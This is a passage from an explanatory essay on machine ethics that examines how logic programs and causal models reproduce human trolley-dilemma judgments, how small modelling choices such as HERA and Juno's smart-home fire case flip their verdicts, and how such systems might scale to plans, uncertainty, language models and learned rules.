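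In one experiment, 56 German students judged four dilemmas of this kind. Each student saw either the versions that redirect the threat or the versions that move a victim, and rated whether the person should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four dilemmas, the students tended to recommend redirecting the threat and to reject moving a victim, although the numbers of people harmed and saved were the same. The difference appeared again in a second experiment, in which 123 students judged a dilemma about a runaway train.

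A programmer could add this as an exception to the general permission rule:

    ab(A) if moves(A, X) and dies(A, X).

Here `X` is a person. Throwing the man off the footbridge moves someone who then dies, whereas changing the switch moves only the trolley. The exception gives the same verdicts on the three standard cases as the Dresden group's exception for direct intentional killing. It also lets the computer derive the footbridge verdict from where people end up, without anyone having to enter the throw as a direct killing.

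Waldmann and Dieterich attribute the effect to what they call intervention myopia, in which people concentrate on whatever the action targets. If it targets the trolley, they compare five deaths with one, but if it targets a person, they compare that person's life with that person's death and give less weight to the people in the background. If this is right, the exception describes a limit of human attention. A program that models human judgment should include the exception, but the designer of a robot would have a reason to leave it out.

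### Personal force in 45 countries

Pushing someone also takes physical effort. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated a set of American experiments on this with 27,502 participants in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Participants rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 9.

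Two comparisons matter most for the programs:

| Comparison | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man off the footbridge with a pole, compared with dropping him by a switch | −0.85 | −1.10 | −0.59 |
| Dropping him by a switch, compared with diverting the trolley onto a side track | −0.99 | −1.47 | −1.46 |

The first row shows the effect of personal force. The man is a means in both versions, and a causal model with one variable for the agent's act would have the same equations for both. The second row compares harm as a means with harm as a side effect when the agent only throws a switch. Ratings fell in every cluster in both rows, so people seem to care about personal force, which the programs leave out, as well as the distinction between means and side effects, which the programs compute.

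Bago and colleagues also tested whether using someone as a means matters more when the agent uses personal force. They found strong evidence that it does in the Western cluster, evidence just short of their preset threshold in the Southern cluster, and weak evidence in the Eastern cluster.

Bago and colleagues left 80.6% of the participants out of their main analysis, often because those people already knew dilemmas of this kind. The effects in the table remained when everyone was included. The participants were mostly young, educated and online, so the results may not hold for everyone in those countries.

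### Predicting which dilemmas are hard

A causal model might predict how hard people find a choice, even if it can't predict what they will choose. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues predicted that people would find the trolley dilemma harder than the overloaded boat dilemma, because HERA's utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict in the first but not in the second. They added a case in which doctors can save unborn triplets only with a treatment that kills the mother. Its equations have the same form as those of the trolley dilemma, so people should find it about as hard.

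Sixty people recruited online saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder one, on the assumption that they should aim to save lives:

| Pair | Choices |
|---|---|
| Triplets or trolley | 30 to 30 |
| Triplets or boat | 38 to 22 |
| Trolley or boat | 44 to 16 |

The result matches what Kuhnert and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is thin. They report the 38–22 split as significant at the 5% level, whereas an exact two-sided test gives a probability of about 5.2%. Participants also used a slider to rate how much harder their chosen dilemma was, and those ratings showed no significant differences. The boat dilemma was the only supposedly easy one in the experiment, so anything unusual about it could explain the result. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled another, about shooting down a hijacked airplane, but didn't test it. They call for a replication with more people.

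### When 56% say yes

A program that outputs only "permissible" or "not permissible" can match one person's opinion of the loop case, but it can't represent a population in which 56% say Ned's action is permissible. The third truth value of the weak completion semantics, "unknown", doesn't help because it means that the program lacks information, while people who disagree about Ned have all read the same story.

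Using several programs, one for each kind of person, can match the survey's results for the three standard cases but not for the loop with the heavy object. Suppose everyone follows one of the three principles or forbids all killing. To match the standard cases, 11% of people would have to be utilitarians, 45% would follow triple effect, 33% would follow double effect and 11% would forbid all killing. Everyone except the last group, or 89%, should then permit the diversion in the loop with the heavy object, but only 72% did. Differences in wording between the stories might explain some of the gap.

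This mixture also implies that a third of people would distinguish between the two loop cases. Among people who judged both in one session, only 5.8% did. Hauser and colleagues think that seeing two similar stories together led people to answer both the same way. If so, people's verdicts depend partly on what they have just read, which a fixed set of rules for each person would not account for.

The main alternative is a model that produces probabilities. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) starts with a causal model that includes the agent's choices and values. An outcome counts as intended if the agent would have chosen differently had that outcome been left out of the model. In the ordinary side-track case, the one man's death is not intended, because the agent would still act if it were left out. Saving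 the five is intended, because without it the agent would have no reason to act.

An observer doesn't know what the agent values, so the model considers many possible agents, including a few who want to kill. It keeps those who would have acted as the real agent did and works out how likely it is that the agent intended harm. Permissibility is then a weighted sum:

    permissible = 0.8 × f(1 − chance of intended harm)
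                + 0.2 × g(lives saved − lives lost)

The functions `f` and `g` are S-shaped curves that convert their inputs into numbers between 0 and 1. The result is the probability that someone will call the action permissible.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the side-track case, with different numbers of people on each track and sometimes the agent's brother on one of them. The model's results correlated with the answers at 0.97, although the model has five adjustable parameters, including the weight of 0.8. People judged it highly impermissible to kill two strangers to save one, but permissible to kill two to save the agent's brother. The Dresden preference clause counts only deaths, so it can't distinguish these cases.

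The experiment didn't include the loop case. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues only checked that their model makes the loop less permissible than the side track, as earlier studies had found. The model can be tested more strictly with their published formula. Suppose five people will live and one will die, and the observer sees a 5% chance that the agent wants the man dead. For the side track, the formula gives 0.84, not far from the survey's 89%. In the loop case, the model implies that the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but doesn't intend his death. If the hit counts as intended harm, the formula gives 0.16. If only the death counts, it gives 0.84 again. The survey's 56% for the loop is well between the two, so the problem of closeness affects this model too.

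The Dresden group could also produce graded verdicts by extending its semantics beyond three truth values, which Deckert and colleagues list as future work. Łukasiewicz's logic allows any truth value between 0 and 1, so a program could give `permissible(change)` the value 0.56. But a statement being 56% true is different from 56% of people accepting it, so the group would still have to explain how the two are related.

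### What agreement would show

Popular judgments are the right benchmark for a program if the aim is a theory of how people reason, as it is for the Dresden group. If most people reason badly about trolley problems, a good theory of human reasoning should reproduce their mistakes.

Matching three majority verdicts is still weak support for such a theory, because several different rules produce the same verdicts. An exception for direct intentional killing, one for moving a victim and one for personal force all permit the two diversions and forbid the push. To choose between them, researchers need cases where the rules give different verdicts. Dropping the man by a switch is one, because it moves a victim without personal force. Bago and colleagues found that people rate it as less acceptable than diverting the trolley but more acceptable than pushing with a pole, so an exception for personal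 force can't be the whole explanation.

Using the same agreement as a guide to right action requires a further premise. The simplest one would look like this in a program:

    permissible(A) if most_people_permit(A).

A rule that permits whatever most people accept would let the programmer decide every case by survey, without a causal model. It would also have permitted slavery wherever most people accepted it.

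A more plausible premise is that people's judgments are fallible evidence about ethics, and that a moral principle should explain them if it can. Philosophers rely on something like this whenever they test a principle against a case, as Thomson did by asking people about Foot's driver. On this view, a program that matches widespread judgments gains some support as a guide to action, but the amount depends on what produces the judgments. People's objection to the push may be good evidence if they object because they see that it uses a man's body without his consent, but it is poor evidence if they object because the push draws their attention away from the other five people, even if people in many countries share the objection.

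The comparison with grammar doesn't remove this difficulty, because an action can be wrong even if everyone accepts it, whereas a sentence that all English speakers accept is good English. Hauser, Young and Cushman hope that descriptions of moral judgment can eventually inform recommendations about real problems such as euthanasia, but they acknowledge that this step is difficult.

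## Brittleness: when small modelling choices change the verdict

A program is brittle if a small change in how someone writes the model reverses its verdict. According to the fourth premise, a programmer can specify "good" and "abnormal" without deciding each case by hand. General settings did work for the three medical treatments, but agreement on a few familiar cases is weak evidence about how a program will behave in a new one. If the program is brittle, the programmer can't trust general settings and has to go back to checking cases one at a time.

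### A fire at night

Dennis and Michael Fisher describe a failure from their work on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA that controls a smart home. The home can turn on the lights and try to evacuate the residents. One night a fire breaks out. As a logic program, the model is roughly:

    lights_on if turn_lights_on.
    can_see if lights_on.
    can_see if daylight.
    leave if evacuate and can_see.
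    safe if leave.
    safe if not danger.
    danger if fire.

The last rule comes from a talk by Dennis, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses resources, and safety has a utility of +10. The home intends people to leave when it evacuates them, and intends the lights to be on when it turns them on. Dennis and Fisher expected it to evacuate people and turn on the lights. The double-effect reasoner did not permit this, because having the lights on was slightly bad and also a means to safety.

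The table applies HERA's five conditions to turning on the lights and evacuating together, counting any missing utility as 0. The last two columns show possible repairs.

| Condition | Original values | Cost moved to power use | Safety also listed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act isn't bad in itself | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No intended consequence is bad | Fails | Passes | Passes |
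| Some intended consequence is good | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The total is above zero | Passes (9) | Passes (9) | Passes (9) |

Dennis and Fisher discuss only the failure of the condition about means, but the original values fail three conditions. The home intends the lights to be on, which is bad, and it intends people to leave, which has no utility of its own. It therefore intends nothing good, so it wouldn't evacuate anyone in daylight either.

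Doing less isn't permissible either. Turning on the lights alone has a total of −1, and evacuating in the dark and doing nothing each have a total of 0, so all three fail the last condition. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) explains that Juno does nothing by default when no action is permissible. The home therefore does nothing, even though that is also impermissible under its own principle.

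Even in the last column, whether the residents get out depends on whether the programmer uses ≥ or >. In words, Dennis and Fisher require each intended consequence to have a utility of at least 0, but their formula requires more than 0. Under the formula, the repaired home still fails the second condition, because it intends the lights to be on and this now has a utility of exactly 0.

### Moving the cost downstream

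The developers of Juno couldn't agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights:

    power_used if lights_on.

The −1 moves from `lights_on` to `power_used`. In this model, using power doesn't help anyone see or leave, so nothing bad is a means to safety any more. As the table shows, this change isn't enough by itself, and the programmer must also list safety as something the home intends.

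The repair leaves all the earlier rules unchanged, and every intervention on the earlier variables has the same result. The total utility of each option also stays the same, so a utilitarian reasoner would give the same verdict on both models. But moving the −1 removes the double-effect reasoner's objection about means. Two models can therefore give the same results for the fire, the lights and the total value of every option, yet lead to different verdicts on what is permissible. This is a serious problem for the claim that a program derives permissibility from the causal facts.

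The repaired model is plausibly more accurate, because wasting energy is bad and light isn't, but that is a judgment about what is bad rather than about what causes what. The repair also depends on the model's level of detail. A lamp shines because it draws current, so a more detailed model would put the use of power before the light and make that use a means again. The programmer would then have to count something later as the bad effect, such as emissions from a power station.

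The same move can also make a rule too permissive. If the footbridge model attaches the harm to the man's death instead of to the collision, double effect permits the push, as seen in the problem of closeness.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest limiting such moves with a rule that variables shouldn't be logically related, because some interventions on related variables make no sense. For example, nobody can make Martha say "hello" loudly without making her say "hello". This rule stops a programmer from excusing the care robot's lie by moving the harm from Mr Smith's false belief to his being deceived, since he can't believe the lie without being deceived. But the rule allows the split that permits the push, since a man could miraculously survive a collision with a trolley.

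Other values in the same system cause similar problems. In Dennis's talk, leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Leaving is a means to safety, so that version would not evacuate people even in daylight. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues avoid both problems by giving electricity its own variable and setting the utility of leaving to 0 during a fire. But one of their examples gives being awake at night a utility of −1. If a programmer added the sensible rule that people can leave only if they are awake, waking them would become a forbidden means of saving them.

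### Facts left out

A model can also go wrong by omitting a relevant fact. Sarmiento and colleagues, in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, consider whether it is permissible to make a vaccine compulsory. At first this looks like a conflict between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one gender or ethnic group. A program with no variable for allergies could have correct rules and sensible values and still give the wrong verdict.

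Saptawijaya and Pereira give a trolley example in which one fact reverses the verdict. On a foggy day, the agent can't see that the side track loops back to the main one. As far as the agent knows, the five people would be saved whether or not the trolley hit the man, so double effect permits the diversion. When the fog lifts, the agent learns about the loop and the same test forbids it. The program represents this with two rules:

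    sidetrack(straight) if foggy.
    sidetrack(loop) if not foggy.

These rules work as a record of what the agent believes, but they don't describe causes, since fog doesn't straighten a railway track. A programmer who used them to work out what would have happened without the fog would wrongly conclude that the track would have had a different shape.

In a continuation of the story, the man on the track is too light to stop the trolley. The agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track instead, then learns that a heavy man was inside it. Saptawijaya and Pereira report that the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit this man, which makes the collision with him a means. But their program also includes the fact `heavy_enough(cart)`, so blocking only the collision with the man still lets the trolley hit the cart and stop. The program as written therefore makes the harm to the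 man a side effect, and double effect permits the push, whereas removing the fact about the cart would make the harm a means.

### Variables drawn differently

Two programmers who know the same facts can divide them into variables differently. Some programs treat the man's death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this makes pulling the lever bad in itself, much like shooting someone, and that this badness is only "a product of the formalisation". They recommend giving the lever an effect on the trolley's movement and letting the program derive the death.

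Lindner and Möllney (2019) describe the same choice in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. Their deontological principle permits any act that isn't bad in itself, so it permits pulling the lever, which many textbooks say deontology forbids. A programmer can reproduce the textbook verdict by giving the act a negative utility, which Lindner and Möllney think is justified if the programmer regards pulling the lever and causing the death as the same thing. They conclude that moral judgment depends on how one conceptualises a situation as well as on principles.

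The choice of variables can also change what counts as a cause. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the world determines the correct equations once a modeller has chosen the variables, but the choice itself is partly subjective. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern starts with two unrelated events, A and B, that both happen. He then adds a variable X, which is in fact 1, and a rule that B does not happen if A and X are both 0. Because X is 1, removing A alone still makes no difference to B. But the Halpern–Pearl definition of cause allows X to be held at 0, and B then depends on A, so A counts as a cause of B.

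Adding another variable can cancel this effect, so that A stops being a cause. Halpern proves that the answer can keep alternating forever as variables are added, even though each model preserves all the relations between the previous model's variables. He finds this disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice, because a new variable rarely makes a difference except in highly abnormal circumstances. If the definition treats a variable's breaking its own equation as abnormal, and ignores alternatives less normal than what happened, extra variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but not the reverse. This kind of normality needn't involve moral norms, so it avoids the circularity discussed earlier.

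HERA's but-for test doesn't have this instability, because it uses only interventions that the larger model must preserve. In the smart home, adding `power_used` changes nothing until the programmer moves the −1. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that if a causal verdict stays the same in increasingly detailed models, that is a strong reason to accept it. There is no similar test for where to attach a harm, because adding detail only gives the programmer more places to attach it.

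### Exceptions nobody listed

A model can have the right facts and variables and still lack an exception. AI researchers call a version of this the qualification problem. John McCarthy's example is using a rowing boat to cross a river. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions one lists, someone can think of another.

Abnormality predicates partly solve this problem, because a program can conclude that the boat will cross without checking every condition. But the programmer still has to write down what makes `ab` true. If the programmer forgets a moral exception, the program permits the action and may never produce any sign of the mistake, whereas forgetting about leaks becomes an obvious mistake when the boat sinks.

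The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a view called moral particularism, on which morality doesn't depend on general principles. Normally, having borrowed a book from someone is a reason to return it to them. In one of Dancy's examples, the lender turns out to have stolen the book from a library, and the borrower then has no reason to return it to the lender. An argument against finite lists of exceptions can start from such cases:

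1. A feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another.
2. The circumstances that make this difference can lose their own effect when further circumstances are present.
3. These circumstances have no end, and no general description covers them all.
4. A program contains only a finite list of exceptions.
5. Therefore, every program gives the wrong verdict in some possible case.

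The first two premises are plausible but don't establish the third. Consider a staircase lamp with a switch on each floor:

    lamp if up1 and not up2.
    lamp if up2 and not up1.

Moving one switch up can turn the lamp on or off, depending on the other switch's position, yet two rules cover every case. A finite list can also cover unlimited situations, because one exception for direct killing applies to every action. The third premise therefore needs its own support. The best evidence for it is that philosophers keep finding counterexamples to proposed principles, which is a good reason for doubt but does not prove the premise.

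Even if the conclusion is true, it may not matter much for a machine with a narrow job. A smart home has to handle fires, sleeping children and broken lamps, and a list could be good enough for these without covering every possible case.

### Ranking principles instead of listing exceptions

A programmer can also rank ethical properties instead of writing exceptions one by one. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives each property a priority. In its illustrative ranking, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying breaches only truthfulness, so the program selects the lie without an explicit rule that permits lying to save a life.

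This approach would give the right verdict in the smart home case, because doing nothing endangers life and turning on the lights breaches none of the ranked properties. One ranking also settles many conflicts that would otherwise need separate exceptions, so it handles the qualification problem better than a longer list of exceptions.

But the ranking is also brittle. Each property is either violated or not, so killing one person and letting five die could both count as the same violation, endangering life. Drechsler and Plump also treat non-discrimination as a hard constraint, which overrides every ranked property. Suppose nearly everyone allergic to the vaccine belongs to one ethnic group, and there is no time to test individuals. If the programmer classes exempting the whole group as discrimination, the program will reject the exemption and vaccinate people who may die. A user who notices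 the problem can change the constraint.

### Checking every scenario

Model checking can find some of these failures in advance. A model checker tests whether a stated property holds for every combination of facts in a model, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't, such as "fire, no daylight, no evacuation". Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues used one to prove that a utilitarian Juno and a Kantian Juno always evacuate in a fire, whatever order the context changes in. They don't report a result for double effect.

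The value of such a proof depends on how the property is worded. This property requires only that the home *attempt* an evacuation. A home that sounded the alarm but left the lights off would satisfy it, even if nobody could see well enough to leave.

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two uses of verification. One is to check that a program follows its ethical theory. For a robot programmed with Isaac Asimov's three laws, the checker tried every ranking of two or three tasks. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law, on protecting itself, only if every alternative broke the first or second. This kind of check doesn't test whether the laws are good. The other use is to check the theory against cases where the right answer is clear. For example, a pilotless aircraft should make an emergency landing on a public road only if no empty field is available.

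The second use works well against badly placed values, because one property can cover thousands of combinations. It is also much more thorough than the ethical Turing test described in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which a machine passes if enough of its choices match an ethicist's. A home that handles fires badly at night could still pass that test if the ethicist asked only about fires in daylight.

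Verification can't find a fact that the model leaves out, since none of the combinations it checks will include that fact. Drechsler and Plump accept that any proof holds only relative to the model of the world and the chosen specification. Verification finds a missing exception only if someone has stated a property that the program violates without that exception. The property "evacuate in a fire" is also a moral rule, and most people trust it more than the doctrine the program was using.

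Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against the simpler safeguard of having the people affected approve the values. A resident could agree with every rule and both utilities without noticing that together they keep everyone in a burning house.

### Overriding old rules

Once someone finds a failure, they can add a rule that overrides the faulty one. Saptawijaya and Pereira demonstrate this with a robot that must save a princess by fighting one of her two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. The robot starts with no moral rule and does nothing. It then adopts a utilitarian rule, which allows a fight only if the robot's chance of survival is above 0.6. Its chance is 0.7 against the ninja and 0.4 against the spider, so it fights the ninja.

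The princess objects to killing humans and imposes a rule against it. The two rules together leave the robot with no acceptable fight, so it abandons her. She then adds a "knight" rule that she must be saved no matter what, and the robot fights the spider and loses. Each update works as intended but creates a problem that calls for another update.

Some systems make overriding difficult. In Juno, a context such as "night" or "fire" can change the default utilities, but two contexts that can occur together must not give the same consequence different utilities. If "night" makes being awake bad, a programmer can't add that being awake is fine in a fire, because a fire can happen at night. The programmer has to change "night" to "night without a fire", and do the same for every later exception.

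Updating is a reasonable answer to the qualification problem, since the list can improve even if nobody can finish it. It doesn't answer the particularist, because the program still has a finite list at any given moment. It also works only after someone has noticed a mistake, and in the smart home example that could be after the fire.

### Generated explanations

Mistakes are easier to notice when a program outputs reasons for its verdicts. Lindner and Möllney extended HERA to extract reasons from the formula for each moral principle. A *sufficient* reason is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the verdict, and a *necessary* reason is a condition without which the verdict would have been different. In one example, with one person on each track and a principle that forbids causing harm, the program's explanation is that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death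 of the person on the side track.

In the smart home, such a program could report that the lights are bad and that they cause the residents to be safe. Most people would notice the error at once. The program computes these reasons from the formula, so it should also avoid the earlier mistake about the overloaded boat, where the explanation cited a fact that made no difference.

Explanations are less helpful when a verdict has several independent grounds. If pulling the lever kills two people, either death is enough to forbid it, and Lindner and Möllney show that no necessary reason is then part of a sufficient one. In the smart home example, a programmer who saw only the explanation about means would move the cost of the lights, but the home would still forbid evacuation because none of the intended consequences was good.

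Speed is another limit, since explaining a simple verdict under double effect took several minutes on a desktop computer in 2019. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow during a fire. Explanations also can't include facts missing from the model, such as an allergy.

### One failure, several repairs

Explicit rules have a real advantage here, because Dennis and Fisher traced the failure to a particular condition and number that anyone can read and change. But finding the fault doesn't settle how to fix it. A programmer could drop the ban on harmful means, but would then lose some welcome verdicts. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), for example, the same ban stops a home from switching on a video game to keep a child quiet, because the model counts the game as bad for the child.

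At least four narrower repairs would let the home turn on the lights in a fire, assuming that people's safety is the only thing it intends. They disagree about other cases:

| Repair | Turning on lights in a fire | Waking residents in a fire | Throwing the man off the footbridge to save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach every cost to the end of a causal chain | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Forbid only harm to people as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
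| Allow a harmful means if the good is at least ten times as large | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Always permit evacuation in a fire | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The table assigns a utility of −1 to waking someone, the same as for the lights, and treats the collision as the harm in the footbridge case unless the repair places the harm elsewhere. The last two repairs give the most plausible verdicts here. But "always permit evacuation" applies only to fires, and the ratio of ten would permit throwing a man off a bridge to save ten others. Anyone who finds that unacceptable will want a higher ratio, but the home then couldn't turn on the lights unless safety were also worth more than 10.

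A programmer can state any of the first three repairs in general terms, as the fourth premise requires, but has to decide some cases by hand to see which repair agrees with those decisions. Philosophers test principles this way too, and a few well-chosen cases can rule out a bad setting for thousands of other cases. The premise is therefore believable only in a weaker form, in which the programmer judges enough cases to test the general settings, but not every case.

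## From hand-written cases to working AI systems

The fifth premise is that the method extends beyond hand-written examples. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues hoped to handle dilemmas from the Moral Machine automatically.

That would be fairly easy. In a typical Moral Machine case, a driverless car with failed brakes can stay in its lane or swerve, and each option kills a listed group. The causal structure hardly changes between cases, so a short script could write the starting states. The victims differ, for example in age and in whether they are crossing legally. The Dresden preference clause counts only deaths, so most of the new work would be on the moral rules.

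A robot in a real house has to choose among long plans without being given a list of options and victims, and without knowing exactly what each plan will do. It also needs a causal model and moral rules for situations that no programmer described in advance.

### Checking whole plans

The trolley programs evaluate a single act, but most tasks require several. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* describes an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues in which a robot saves people, played by other robots, by moving in front of them as they approach danger. When two people are equally far away, the robot may keep switching between them and save neither. If it chose a whole plan and kept to it, it might at least save one.

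Judging each step separately can also give the wrong verdict. As Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), a utilitarian robot that did this could never accept a temporary loss for the sake of a larger gain later. They therefore define six principles for whole plans and work out how hard it is to check a plan against each:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
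|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Leaving out steps could not remove any harm from the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets the deontological and instrumental-harm conditions, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a total utility above zero | co-NP-complete |
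| Utilitarian | No reachable state has a higher utility than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any of the harms in its final state | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. To check the deontological principle, the computer only needs to read through the plan once, looking for bad actions.

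With a co-NP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to confirm but a "yes" may not be. One can show that a plan violates "do no harm" by naming a harm and the steps to leave out, then simulating the shorter plan to check that the harm no longer occurs. Showing that the plan is permissible requires ruling out every combination of steps, and a 60-step plan has about a billion billion of them.

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Here the computer has to consider everything the robot could have done instead, including plans unlike the one it chose. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can check any of the last five principles quickly in every case.

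The test for means is hard because several steps can contribute to the same result. Suppose a robot turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Both steps brighten the room, so the object stays visible if that effect is removed from one step, but not if it is removed from both. Removing an effect from every step doesn't always work either. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp ends up in the same state when both presses are cancelled, but in a different state when only one is. Lindner and colleagues therefore check every combination of steps.

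This handles some cases of overdetermination, but each test removes only one kind of fact. If each of the two men roped together on the footbridge had his own variable, the test would still treat both collisions as side effects.

Utilitarianism looks simple when Hank has two options, because the program only has to compare two totals. It becomes hard when a robot must know the best result it could have achieved. The deontological principle takes little computation because the programmer has already made the moral judgments. In the footbridge model, for example, the programmer gives pushing a utility of −1. An agent could store a rule for every possible input, though somebody would have to write those rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, a 2023 paper, notes that such an agent could act in constant time but would need space to store the rules.

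These results describe the worst case. A short household plan may be quick to check, and a designer can limit the length of plans, much as the Dresden group limits the size of states. Complexity alone therefore doesn't refute the fifth premise.

Plans, unlike single acts, also raise the question of whether a robot may injure someone if it heals them before the plan ends. The principles permit this because they are applied to harms in the final state. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a programmer who objects can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true until the plan ends.

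### Uncertain outcomes

The certain outcomes of the published cases are, as *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* points out, far from how the real world works. Probabilistic logic programs drop this assumption. Among the systems by Pereira and co-authors, Dyoub and colleagues list one called Probabilistic EPA. A probabilistic program for a risky diversion might read:

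    0.1 : derails if divert.
    saved if divert and not derails.

The computer weights the cases in which the trolley does and doesn't derail by their probabilities. Suppose the diversion saves a net one life if the trolley stays on the rails, but has a 10% chance of derailing it into a crowded platform, for a net loss of 20 lives. If the computer applies the moral rule to each case separately, the diversion is good with probability 0.9. If it averages the outcomes first, the result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 lives, so the diversion does more harm than good on average. The programmer has to choose whether to apply the rule before or after averaging, and the probabilities can't be used to determine which is right.

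Whether a harm counts as a means also becomes a matter of degree. If the trolley has a 20% chance of stopping by itself and is certain to stop if it hits the heavy man, the collision raises the chance of rescue by 80 percentage points. A programmer has to specify how large an increase makes a harm a means.

Small risks also add up over a plan. Suppose a rule ignores any risk of death below 1%. A robot that runs 100 errands, each with an independent risk just under that limit, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one death. But if the limit applies to the combined risk of everything the robot ever does, the robot will eventually have to stop working.

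A care robot may be uncertain about both causes and values. For example, it may not know whether a lie would get Mr Smith to exercise, or how much he would mind being deceived.

### Where the causal model comes from

In the Edinburgh session, students enter each HERA case as a structured text file. For a narrow physical task, engineers can instead build a simulator once, and the robot can use it to predict the effects of its actions. Simulators help less when the relevant facts are about promises, motives or who is responsible for what.

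Language models can extract such facts from a written description, but *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that they should not make the final decision. A language model predicts words from the words before them, so an event mentioned early in a story can affect its estimate of an unrelated later event. Word order, irrelevant detail and the distance between two events in the text can all affect which causes it finds.

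The argument from word prediction isn't decisive, because a system might need to represent causes to predict words well. But it suggests a useful test, which is to tell the same story in a different order, add irrelevant details and see whether the model still produces the same causal rules.

In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) divided the work between a language model and a fixed algorithm. In one of their stories, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. When asked whether Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, most people say yes.

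The language model first lists the events in order, then labels each one by whether it was necessary or sufficient for the breakdown, whether it broke a norm and whether it was intentional. The algorithm uses these labels to reach a verdict. Here, Kate's omission counts as a cause because it contributed to the breakdown and was intentional.

On 1,093 stories, this method raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority human judgment from 63.8% to 71.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.7% to 70.5%. Four people who judged 100 of the stories averaged 65.75%. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

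GPT-4o scored 58.7% without help and 58.5% when it extracted all the relevant facts but drew its own conclusion. Its score rose to 68.1% only when the algorithm drew the conclusion. This result supports separating the extraction of facts from the reasoning, as the logic programmers do.

However, one of the extracted facts is whether somebody broke a norm. A program that used these causal verdicts to decide what is permissible would therefore depend on a moral judgment the language model had already made, and the circularity objection would apply again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model alone isn't enough to identify causes and call for a more formal component. For example, a programmer could have the model describe only who did what and use a solver for the causal test.

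### Learning rules from judged cases

A robot also needs moral rules, which can come from examples. Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logic programs. The learner receives background knowledge, judged cases and a list of conditions that a rule may contain. It looks for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson applied this method to ethics in the 2000s. Dyoub and colleagues describe two of the Andersons' systems: MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. Both assign weights to several prima facie duties and use example cases to learn when one action takes precedence over another. This is a partial answer to Ross, who left conflicts between duties to judgment. People still judge the cases, but the systems search for a pattern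 in those judgments.

The customer-service chatbot described earlier shows how the rules develop. After two examples, it has learned that an answer is unethical if it makes a claim without evidence. The trainer then adds two more:

| Answer | Exploits emotions | Spreads a false belief | Trainer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without our product you become fat" | Yes | Yes | Unethical |
| Another sales message | Yes | No | Not unethical |

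The learner now has two rules:

    unethical(A) if answer(A) and no_evidence(A).
    unethical(A) if answer(A) and false_belief(A).

The system inferred that the first message was wrong because of the false belief and not because of the appeal to emotions. Anyone can read the rules, and there is reason to disagree with them. Dyoub and colleagues write that arousing fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical, but a single label led the system to rules that allow it as long as the answer has evidence and spreads no false belief.

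`no_evidence` also has to be a stated fact. The fourth example doesn't mention evidence, so if the program inferred `no_evidence` by default negation, the first rule would reject an answer that the trainer accepted.

The learner could build rules only from a list of conditions: missing evidence, false beliefs and exploited emotions. It could not learn a rule about products that are dangerous for people with an allergy, however many labelled answers it was given, because nobody had listed that condition.

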